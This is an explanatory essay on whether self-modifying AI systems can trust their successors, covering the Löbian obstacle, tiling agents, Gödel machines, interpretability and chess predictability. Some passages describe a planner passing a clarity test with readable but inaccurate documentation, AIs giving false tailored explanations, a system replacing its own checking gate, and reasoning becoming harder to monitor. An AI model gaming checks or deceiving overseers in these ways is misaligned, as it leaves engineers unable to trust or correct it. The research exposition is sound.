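Repeated tests would show how a new version behaves on the tasks they include, but a system deciding whether to adopt a rewrite also needs to know how the new version will behave in other situations. If the new version is more capable, the old one has to judge it on general grounds, without predicting each decision, as Deep Blue's programmers judged their program. It is much less clear when a program can be justified in trusting its own successor.

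*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to change it. Whether the earlier version trusts the later one therefore depends on which changes are available. A set of properties "tiles" if each version trusts the next in this way, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. The definition also covers people. A courier company trusts its new route planner if it would leave the planner alone, and the planner trusts the company's engineers if it would leave them free to alter it.

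### Statements that cover every decision

The standard model of a rational agent allows little such trust, because the agent has to make every later decision in advance. To compare two actions by expected utility, it must first work out what it would do in every situation that might follow. If it will make 20 further decisions, each after one of 10 possible traffic reports, it has to plan for 10²⁰ sequences of reports. In a 2015 report on Vingean reflection, MIRI objected to the model for this reason and turned to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. MIRI thought real systems were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but called formal proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

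A proof can cover decisions without naming any of them. By reading a new planner's code, the old planner might establish that whatever the new one does, it will first have proved the action safe. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design that produces statements of this kind. It has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation;
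- a suggester, which may be highly intelligent and which nobody fully trusts, and which looks for something better;
- a verifier, which accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof.

The proof must use a formal theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. An example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the verifier can be far simpler than the suggester. For an observation o, a suggested action a and a fallback action f(o), the suggester must prove:

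EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

In the courier company, the fallback might be yesterday's route and the suggester might be a neural network. The verifier can do its check without information about how the network found a new route. If the proof fails, the van takes yesterday's route. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the system's expected utility will be at least as high as its fallback's.

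Fallenstein and Soares treat self-modification as an ordinary action, one that leaves the agent with a different policy. To approve a successor built to the same design, the agent has to prove that:

1. the value of the rewrite is the average value of what the successor will do, weighted by how likely it is to make each observation;
2. the successor's fallback is at least as good as the present one;
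3. whatever the successor observes, its action will be at least as good as its own fallback.

The first two are claims about the world and the new fallback. For the third, the agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take either its fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The agent then has to conclude that what T proves about the action is true.

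### The Löbian obstacle

An engineer who believes the axioms of T can easily make that step, but the agent has to make it inside T. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, severely limits when the agent can do so. The theorem holds for any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

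Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Let T* be T with the added axiom "S is false". T* then proves that T does not prove S. But if T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction, and T* can prove this too. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that T contradicts "S is false", so T proves S.

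Applied to the planner, this produces what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on tiling agents:

1. The planner takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same theory.
2. From the successor's code, the planner can prove that T proves safe any action the successor takes.
3. To approve the successor, the planner has to prove that any action the successor takes is safe.
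4. To get from line 2 to line 3, T has to prove, for every possible action, "if T proves this action safe, it is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it also proves safe.
6. T would therefore have to prove every possible action safe, including driving down a closed road.

If T also proves that driving down a closed road is unsafe, T is inconsistent. So a consistent T that proves even one action unsafe can't supply line 4.

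The obstacle arises only when the planner has to rely on a general statement. The planner could instead approve the successor by working out which actions the successor will take and proving each of them safe, but the planner cannot foresee those actions if the successor is much more capable.

The problem arises even if the successor is no more capable than the planner. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical copy, so an agent may be unable to justify leaving its code alone. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, notes from a MIRI workshop, calls one consequence the AI suicide problem, in which an agent with a strict safety rule would want to destroy itself because it could not prove that it would be safe in the future.

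### The procrastination paradox

The problem cannot be solved by giving T an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom. Logicians know how to write such a self-referring axiom, but by Löb's theorem the resulting theory proves every statement. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an example agent that does not depend on a particular formal theory.

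The agent's goal is for someone to press a button, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it does nothing. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

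By the same reasoning, a planner handling a parcel with no delivery date could keep it in the depot forever. A deadline would prevent this. If the parcel had to ship within ten days, the version running on the tenth day could not pass the job to a later version.

An agent that uses ZFC with no extra axiom presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its later self will get the job done. Here the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from putting the job off. A remedy therefore has to let the agent rely on its successor's proofs without letting every version leave the work to the next.

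Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that trust might be easier to establish that way. But Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that assigned probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein found that it has nearly the same procrastination paradox.

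### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy uses a different theory for each version of the agent. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory contain the one before it plus the axiom that everything the earlier theory proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on.

This chain avoids Löb's theorem because no theory has to prove its own soundness, but it allows only seven rewrites. A planner that started with T₅₂ and rewrote itself every week would run out of theories after a year. Each successor would also accept fewer proofs than its predecessor, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the system.

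Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one can rely on the next, so an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. The reliance covers only statements that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check whether it holds up to any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement if a computer can model the environment, since a single failure would refute it.

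"No van ever uses a closed road" and "every parcel arrives within a week" also have the right form. "Every parcel arrives eventually" does not, because a parcel still missing after a year might arrive tomorrow. This restriction also blocks the procrastination paradox, which depends on accepting a successor's proof that someone will eventually press the button.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to fit expected utility into the restricted form. They divide it into rewards at successive times and give later rewards less weight, so that the total has a known upper limit. A computer can then calculate the rewards up to any time and the most that all later rewards could add. This works only if the computer can calculate each reward and weight exactly.

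The workshop notes compare several other designs from the same research:

| Design | Unlimited rewrites? | Avoids the procrastination paradox? | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending chain from T₇ | No | Yes, since it can delay only seven times | Each version uses a weaker theory |
| Marcello's Waterfall | Yes | No | Must change at each step to remain trustworthy to its past self |
| Consistency Waterfall | Yes | Yes | Trusts a modified successor but not an exact copy |
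| Model Polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Trusts an exact copy only for some of its goals |

Both the Consistency Waterfall and Model Polymorphism solve the two original problems, but nobody at the workshop considered either one the final answer. An agent built on a waterfall would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. A Model Polymorphism agent trusts a copy of itself about future decisions but not about current ones.

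The notes use two everyday tasks to show how restrictive this is. In one, the notebook problem, an agent with little memory proves a difficult statement and writes it down. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the statement, but not that the statement is true, so it has to prove it again. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "T proves S", or on "T proves that T proves S", as if it were S. This solves the notebook problem but does not remove the original obstacle.

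In the imitation problem, an agent sees an exact copy of itself make the decision it now faces. Copying the answer would save a lot of computation, but the designs in the table that can approve endless rewrites don't allow it. A reader agreed with this restriction, because an agent without it could be told that it was about to take some action, infer that the action must be safe, and then take it, whatever the action was. The notes' author responded by requiring the copy to have reached its decision without imitating anyone, so some version of the agent has always checked the decision before another relies on it.

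### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, designed in 2003, is an earlier attempt at self-modification by proof. It can change any part of itself, but only after proving that making the change now is better than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a version of their own design. Its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine and keep looking for improvements. If it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory, it can't prove that the new machine's decisions will be good, because it can't prove that the theory is consistent. It could accept a successor with a weaker theory, but would then run into the limits of the descending chain.

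The fallback causes another difficulty, because the machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than staying the same. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement. If the machine stayed the same, it might therefore accept any suggestion, including, by luck, the best possible one. It can't prove that the rewrite would beat that outcome, so it can't justify the rewrite.

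This reasoning applies to a simplified Gödel machine that acts in large separate steps, whereas Schmidhuber's machine runs continuously. Fallenstein and Soares thought the difference did not help, since both machines would have to rely on a theory that cannot prove its own consistency.

### Proving that a proof will exist

A more recent proposal changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. In *Working through a small tiling result*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, Payor considers a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later program in the chain to accept the chocolate, but also wants it to be free to approve a broad range of successors.

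We can call a program good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting from it accepts the chocolate. A natural rule is to accept a successor only if T proves that it is good. But a program that follows this rule can't accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy good, T would have to prove that any successor T proves good is good. That would include a program that refuses chocolate, so by Löb's theorem T would prove that program good, which is false.

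Payor alters the definition. A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is good in this same sense. The program keeps its rule of accepting only successors that T proves good. To show that a copy is good, T has to establish two things:

1. The copy accepts the chocolate. This is written into its code.
2. T proves that every successor the copy accepts is good. This is the copy's rule for accepting successors.

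Both are immediate, so the program accepts its copy. T never needs to prove that its own proofs are true. Payor explains that T can show that a proof will be available whenever a new successor appears, but can't prove in advance that all future proofs of any length are true. These programs also can't procrastinate, because each one has to accept the chocolate itself.

But "good" now has a weaker meaning. Someone who already believes that T proves only true statements can follow the chain and conclude that every successor will accept the chocolate. T can't prove this, and the program approves its successor without such a proof. The person who chose T, rather than the program, now has to judge whether T is reliable.

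Payor calls the method brittle and says others proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The method fails for a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because T would then have to trust its own proofs to remove the extra layer. He thinks a better theory would produce the adjustment automatically, so that nobody would have to design it by hand for each case.

One reader asked whether the programs could settle for a very high probability of safety. Even with unlimited rewrites, failure is not inevitable if the risk of each rewrite falls quickly enough. For example, if the first rewrite has a 0.5% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1%. Payor agreed that realistic systems might need such a standard, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities. If the planner overestimates its own reliability, it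 will also underestimate the risk.

### Trusting a better decision-maker

Probabilities can justify a predictor's trust in its successor even when the predictor can't foresee the successor's decisions. Suppose that the predictor in the three-move game can force its successor to play A, which would win 60% of the time. If the successor picks at random whenever it fails to work out the winning move, the predictor should let the successor choose as long as the successor works out that move more than 40% of the time. To make this judgment, the predictor needs a good estimate of the successor's ability and has to know that the successor is trying to win.

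Demski and colleagues tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. They first had to deal with conflicts between earlier and later versions of an agent that don't come from differences in ability. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying gains $45 on average. After heads, paying looks like a pure loss, so many agents would refuse. Their earlier versions would therefore want to modify them to pay.

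Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict by having an agent make the choice it would have wanted to commit to before learning how things turned out. One version chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues easily proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the modification affects outcomes only through the agent's later choices. But they found the result unsatisfying because the agent has already made all its decisions, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

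In another version of the theory, the agent works out each response separately, when it needs it. It may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red, even though pressing green twice pays more. It would then have a reason to modify itself.

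Their main theorem concerns this second version. It states that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if five assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A change fixes one response to one observation and can't trigger further changes |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as making it unforced |
| Action coordination | The best response to one observation is still best when the agent allows for its best response to another |
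| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent knows that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility, without knowing which one that is |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects that choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option |

An agent has nothing to gain by forcing its later self to respond in a particular way. A forced response can't be worth more than the best response available, and the agent knows that its later self will choose the best one and values that choice at its full worth.

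The most important assumption is faith in joint argmax ("argmax" being the option that scores highest), and it is a strong one. Suppose the planner has 1,000 possible routes for tomorrow. If it evaluated them all, the best would have an expected on-time rate of 96%, but it hasn't done this yet, and its current estimate for whichever route it picks tomorrow is 93%. A rewrite that forced tomorrow's planner to take the 96% route would look like an improvement, even though tomorrow's planner would pick that route anyway. The assumption rules out this kind of underestimate.

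Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle. A logically omniscient planner would easily satisfy the assumption, because it would already know that the best route scores 96%. But it would also know which route that was, and could foresee every choice its successor would make from the same information. Assuming logical omniscience would therefore remove the problem the theorem is meant to solve.

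The theorem allows the agent to know the value of its future choice without knowing the choice itself, but a real system would have to estimate that value. Demski and colleagues, who present their results as sketches, suggest starting from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to settle. Under this method, an agent's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which is supposed to act as its earlier self would have wanted. They offer some conditions that might fix this but do not prove that they would.

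The restriction to single responses also excludes most of the changes a self-modifying system would make. A faster search routine, for example, could alter the planner's response to every traffic report. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax the restriction considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn by experience. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change is good overall, because some of the change's consequences will always lie in the future.

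### What a proof secures

Suppose a planner overcomes the Löbian obstacle and proves that a rewrite will do at least as well as its fallback. The proof is about the planner's model of the world, which Fallenstein and Soares put into the function EU. Their model also allows that the successor may not run as written, perhaps because of outside interference. The planner has to assume a probability for this and a value for what happens next.

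The result can depend entirely on that assumption. Suppose the planner's fallback delivers 90% of parcels on time, and the rewrite would deliver 97% if it ran as written but only 50% if something interfered. If the planner puts the chance of interference at 1%, the expected rate after the rewrite is 96.5%, and it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. If the real chance is 20%, the proof is still valid, but the rewrite will deliver only 87.6% on time on average, which is worse for the company than the fallback.

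The designers must also choose the right property to prove. A proof that on-time deliveries will rise does not cover what the vans do to achieve this, unless the definition of expected utility includes it. Comparing the successor with the fallback can also set a low standard. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a fallback because it is unlikely to destroy the world, but a successor could do better than doing nothing on average and still cause serious harm in some cases.

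Properties of a program's code are easier to prove than properties of the world. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor's source code. An engineer might require every new search routine to come with a proof that it picks only roads from an approved list. A small program could check each proof before the routine is accepted, even if a neural network wrote both the routine and the proof. Because of Rice's theorem, the checker would have to reject some harmless routines.

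A gate that never changes avoids the Löbian obstacle if it checks each routine for a fixed property. It does not have to prove that its future approvals will be correct, because the engineers who installed it have already decided to rely on T. The obstacle returns if the system can replace the gate with another that uses T and has to prove that whatever the new gate approves will be safe. The engineers can keep the decision to replace the gate for themselves, but then the system can't improve the gate on its own.

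A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's LessWrong post about this research, argues for proving safety properties of the whole system rather than trying to prove that every action is safe. The commenter would also want to show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and to check what happens when those assumptions are not quite true. For the courier company, this would include checking what the planner does when the list of approved roads is out of date.

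## Whether self-modification makes a system harder to understand

A system's mechanism can become easier or harder to understand whether or not its decisions and results become easier to predict. For example, an engineer who has a proof that a new search routine uses only approved roads can rely on the routine without knowing how it chooses between them. But the proof does not help her explain why a van took a strange route. She would need to understand the routine to find a fault in it, or to judge whether it would work in another city.

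### Understanding a rule, a part or a decision

Understanding a system can mean knowing the rule by which it chooses, what its parts do, or why it made a particular decision. Deep Blue's programmers knew the rule completely but could not foresee all of its moves, because they could not carry out the search in their heads. With a record of the search, they could explain a surprising move afterward by finding the continuation on which the program had based it.

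A statistical forecaster can predict a system without understanding it. Suppose an analyst who has never seen the route planner's code records which way its vans turn at one junction. They turn left on 184 of 200 mornings, so she forecasts a left turn with 92% probability. As long as the planner and the traffic stay the same, she will be right about 92% of the time. If the planner rewrites itself, her record may become useless, but an engineer who can read the new rule can start working out what has changed.

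Someone who knows a system's complete decision rule may still not understand its individual decisions. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described how a program can run faster by using more space to store answers it needs often instead of recomputing them. In the extreme case, the program becomes one large lookup table. A route planner built this way, with an entry for each of 300 junctions at every hour of the week, would have 50,400 entries. An engineer could predict any turn by looking it up, but she couldn't learn from the table why left was better than right at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday.

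### How self-modification could make a system opaque

When a system keeps changes only because they improve its score on a test, the test does not reward clear code. Suppose a delivery planner tests 100 clear rewrites of its code and 100 tangled ones, and 10% of the clear ones and 20% of the tangled ones improve on-time delivery. The planner will adopt 10 clear changes and 20 tangled ones. Even if both kinds were equally likely to help, half the adopted changes would be tangled.

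Small repairs can also add up to a program nobody understands. The planner might add an exception for market days, another for a narrow bridge and another for school holidays. An engineer could understand each one and still not know what happens when two apply to the same van. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 form 4,950. Her knowledge of the original program also becomes less useful as the code changes. If each rewrite replaced a random fifth of the code, only about 11% of the original would remain after ten rewrites.

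Learned weights are even harder to understand, because no programmer chose them and they have no comments or variable names. A system that replaced sixty lines of its own code with a neural network might become more accurate but lose the only part of its mechanism that an engineer could read.

These are reasons to expect a system to be hard to understand under certain conditions. Yampolskiy has argued for the stronger claim that people will be unable to understand some decisions of an advanced AI, whatever its designers do.

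### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about intelligent systems. Unexplainability means that for some decisions, nobody can explain the decision in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He exempts simple systems such as tic-tac-toe programs.

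He illustrates the first claim with a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation listing all 100 facts and every weight would be accurate but useless, since it would amount to a copy of the network. Giving only the one or two most important facts would make the explanation easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed to the decision.

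For some decisions, though, a short explanation can be exact. Suppose a bank uses a simple scoring system based on 100 facts about each applicant. One applicant's income and repayment record put her 40 points above the threshold, and the other 98 facts together could lower her score by at most 25. Those two facts guarantee approval. If they had put her only 10 points above the threshold, an exact explanation would have to include more facts.

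Yampolskiy argues that some decisions have no short and accurate explanation. He treats explaining as lossless compression, which shortens a message in a way that lets the reader recover all of it. No method can shorten every message. For example, there are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least one of the eight has no shorter code of its own.

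The argument depends on equating explanation with compression. Counting proves that some strings are incompressible, but it doesn't show that an AI's decisions are among them. A network that has learned from data has usually picked up regularities, which make a shorter description possible. Compression also doesn't guarantee comprehension, since people can't read a compressed computer file.

Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and that doing so could be unsafe. Designers could still decide that explainability is worth this drawback.

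The argument for incomprehensibility depends mainly on the idea that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three replies at each turn, the full proof would contain 177,147 lines of play, and reading one every ten seconds without a break would take about 20 days. Other proofs can be far longer. Yampolskiy adds that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true mathematical statements have no proof, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

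But showing that a decision was right differs from explaining why a system made it. If the planner chose a street because it estimated a saving of three minutes, that estimate explains the choice, even if it was wrong and nobody could prove that the street was best. When a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, those steps are always a possible explanation. A person may be unable to follow them, but that is because there are too many, not because of Gödel's theorem. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy list both claims as unproved, because they depend on treating explanation as proof. They list a narrower result as proved, one that defines comprehension as the ability to produce a proof.

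Yampolskiy also proposes ranking algorithms by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand them. He thinks understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than designing it, so people might be able to understand some successors that they could never have invented. He expects that people could not understand some superintelligent decisions at all, and suggests a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. That figure is speculative, because IQ scores compare people with one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is.

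Both claims apply to any sufficiently advanced AI, including one that never changes. Self-modification is relevant to them only if it makes a system too advanced for people to understand.

### A system that redesigns itself to be clear

Programs written by people are a poor standard of clarity. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro described about 30 lines of code in a parallel programming language he had helped develop. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined the code over about six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events could make it fail. He concluded that people should not write software, especially software that safety depends on.

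Omohundro proposed that self-improving systems, rather than human programmers, should write software. Such a system would have formal models of its own program, the programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. Given a precise description of a task, it would produce code and a proof that the code was correct. Omohundro said in 2007 that no such system existed. A system that can rewrite any part of itself could also discard old patches and reorganise its code into separate modules, which human programmers often lack the time to do.

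His argument supports provable code better than readable code. The system he describes looks for the fastest correct program, and he lists techniques for gaining speed, such as writing separate versions of a routine for different cases and storing answers in the program. These make a program longer and often harder for a person to follow. The system's formal model of itself might also be useful only to the system. An engineer at the courier company could have a proof that no van uses a closed road without knowing why the vans avoid the high street.

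### Improvement spread over separate services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single system that rewrites itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and medical advice. The tasks involved in developing AI can also become services. One service might propose new network designs, another might test them and a third might monitor the versions in use. AI technology as a whole could then improve itself rapidly without any one system changing its own code.

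In this arrangement, the courier company would buy a traffic forecaster, a route search and a testing service, which engineers or a development service could use to build each new planner. Each version would stay fixed until the next was released. The traffic forecaster might be a neural network that nobody can interpret, but the engineers would know what data it receives and that it outputs travel times in minutes. If parcels began to arrive late, the engineers could compare the forecaster's predictions with the actual times to find out whether it or the route search was at fault.

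Drexler accepts that neural networks are usually opaque and may remain so, but argues that people can still understand a larger system by controlling what passes between its components. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, although it may infer more than its inputs state directly. The services a system calls on also provide clues about what it is doing. In Drexler's example, a request for help with food preparation would be unremarkable from a system that organises food production, but a request for help with making neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

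Building a system from stable components lets people know what the parts do without knowing how each part works inside. Drexler acknowledges that stable components can still behave unexpectedly in combination. He thinks developers could learn to avoid such combinations, and that this would be easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself.

Drexler does not deny that a single self-modifying agent could become opaque, but he thinks developers have no good reason to build one, because practical engineering generally favours separate components that they can test and replace. Some researchers have built such agents anyway, for example the self-editing Hyperagents of 2026.

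### Whether anyone selects for clarity

Omohundro's system and the planner with its tangled rewrites differ mainly in what a change must achieve before the system keeps it. In the earlier example, the planner adopted 30 of 200 candidate changes. If the company also required every change to be clear, only 5 in 100 candidates would pass, and the planner would need 600 candidates to find 30 changes. The company could easily do this if candidates take little time and computing power to generate and test, but it might not have time if it is racing a competitor that accepts tangled changes.

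The requirement is also only as good as the company's test for clarity. If a change only needed readable documentation, the planner could pass by writing a readable but inaccurate description of the routine. Yampolskiy warns that advanced AIs could give people false explanations tailored to the listeners' abilities and beliefs. He notes that people also make up reasons for their own decisions, as experiments on split-brain patients have shown. In a stricter test, an engineer would use the documentation to predict what would happen if she removed one part of the routine, then remove it to check her prediction.

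A system selected for performance can still be easy to understand. A modular planner may be easier to improve, so a system that makes many successive changes could benefit from keeping its code well organized. But this benefit appears only later, so it would not show up in a test that scores each change separately.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong human players did not already have, and then to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

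They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that they could compare with the network's activations, z, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The larger the product v·z, the more strongly the concept is present in a position. They looked for concepts that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it had rejected:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

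Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small produces a concept that uses few activations. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they looked for a version that seldom chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, but that figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because the step also depended on finding a version that had not yet learned the concept. A further filter compared the remaining concepts with patterns in AlphaZero's games and in human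 games, and removed the 27.1% that were not new enough. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both steps.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

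| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. The 2023 paper describes no control group that attempted both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect unusual moves.

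The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that people can understand a decision they failed to predict. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn, which would weaken the opponent's position. It planned to retreat to the grandmaster's square after that. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what it achieved.

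Another concept, which involved giving up material for space, was harder to learn. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, that such concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them.

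The grandmasters learned some recurring patterns and the reasons for some moves, but not how the network's weights produce its judgments. The researchers chose them because players of their strength were the most likely to grasp the ideas, so less skilled players might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

### Comparisons between networks

Parts of a network can be understandable even if nobody selected for that. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded playing or thinking like a person. Many of these concepts became recoverable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly, so in this respect the network became easier to interpret as it learned to play.

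A concept may be recoverable from a network that doesn't use it. Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero uses known human concepts by shifting its activations slightly towards a concept and giving it puzzles that required that concept. The shift could improve its performance, and the improvement was largest for the concepts they had captured most accurately. This is evidence that those concepts influence its moves.

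The opposite change is also possible. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

These findings come from comparing different models or stages of training, so they do not isolate the effect of self-modification. A new model can differ from its predecessor in size, training data and training method, any of which might affect how well people can understand it. AlphaZero's weights changed as it learned from its own games, but its designers had fixed the network's structure and the procedure that adjusted the weights, so it could not choose between a clear design and an opaque one.

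## Whether stronger systems are harder to predict in experiments

Comparisons between separate systems can still test whether players become harder to predict as they become stronger. Chess provides the most data, since ratings measure skill closely and websites record every move. The theories disagree mainly about predictors weaker than the player they predict. The Deep Blue argument, for instance, places no limit on how well a strong player can predict a weak one. But most of the chess measurements come from strong programs predicting people.

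### Strong engines predicting people

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared the moves of tournament players with the first choice of Rybka 3, a leading chess program of the time. They grouped the games by Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. A rating of 1600 is typical of a club player, and grandmasters are usually above 2500. They left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table gives some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009. The average error is measured in pawns and scaled down when one side was already ahead.

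| Players' rating | Moves that matched the engine's first choice | Average error per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

A forecaster who always named the engine's first choice would therefore have predicted the best players' moves most accurately. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3* report that, in games from 2010 to 2019, the match rate follows a curve as ratings rise, while the average error falls in nearly a straight line.

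Regan and Haworth put the engine's strength at about 2650 to 2700, so it was stronger than almost everyone in the table and roughly equal to the top group. It was good at finding strong moves but had no model of human error. Such a predictor should do better as players improve, as in the version of the three-move game where a weak player's mistakes were random. The result supports the view that more capable players are more predictable, but only for a predictor at least as capable as they are, so it is not evidence against Vinge's principle.

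Regan and Haworth also built a model that gave a probability to every reasonable move. It used the engine's evaluations and two numbers for each group of players. One number represented how well the players could tell apart moves of similar value, and the other how reliably they avoided inferior moves. If five moves were about equally good and the rest much worse, each of the five would get a probability of around 20%.

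For players rated 2700, the model implied a match rate of 56.2%, almost exactly the real figure. It was within 1.5 percentage points for every group from those years. This is weaker evidence than a forecast of new games would be, because Regan and Haworth had fitted the two numbers to the same games. Even so, the model came close to the total number of matches while remaining very uncertain about any particular move.

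### Forced moves and ties

A player's moves also depend on the positions the player reaches. When only one move avoids a quick defeat, any competent player will probably find it, so a forecaster needs to know little about who is playing. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that people steer their games into positions with fewer reasonable moves than programs do, even in tournaments where people could consult programs before each move.

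A strong engine could therefore be harder to predict than a grandmaster partly because it keeps more options open, which would affect predictors of any strength. A fair comparison has to use the same positions for every player.

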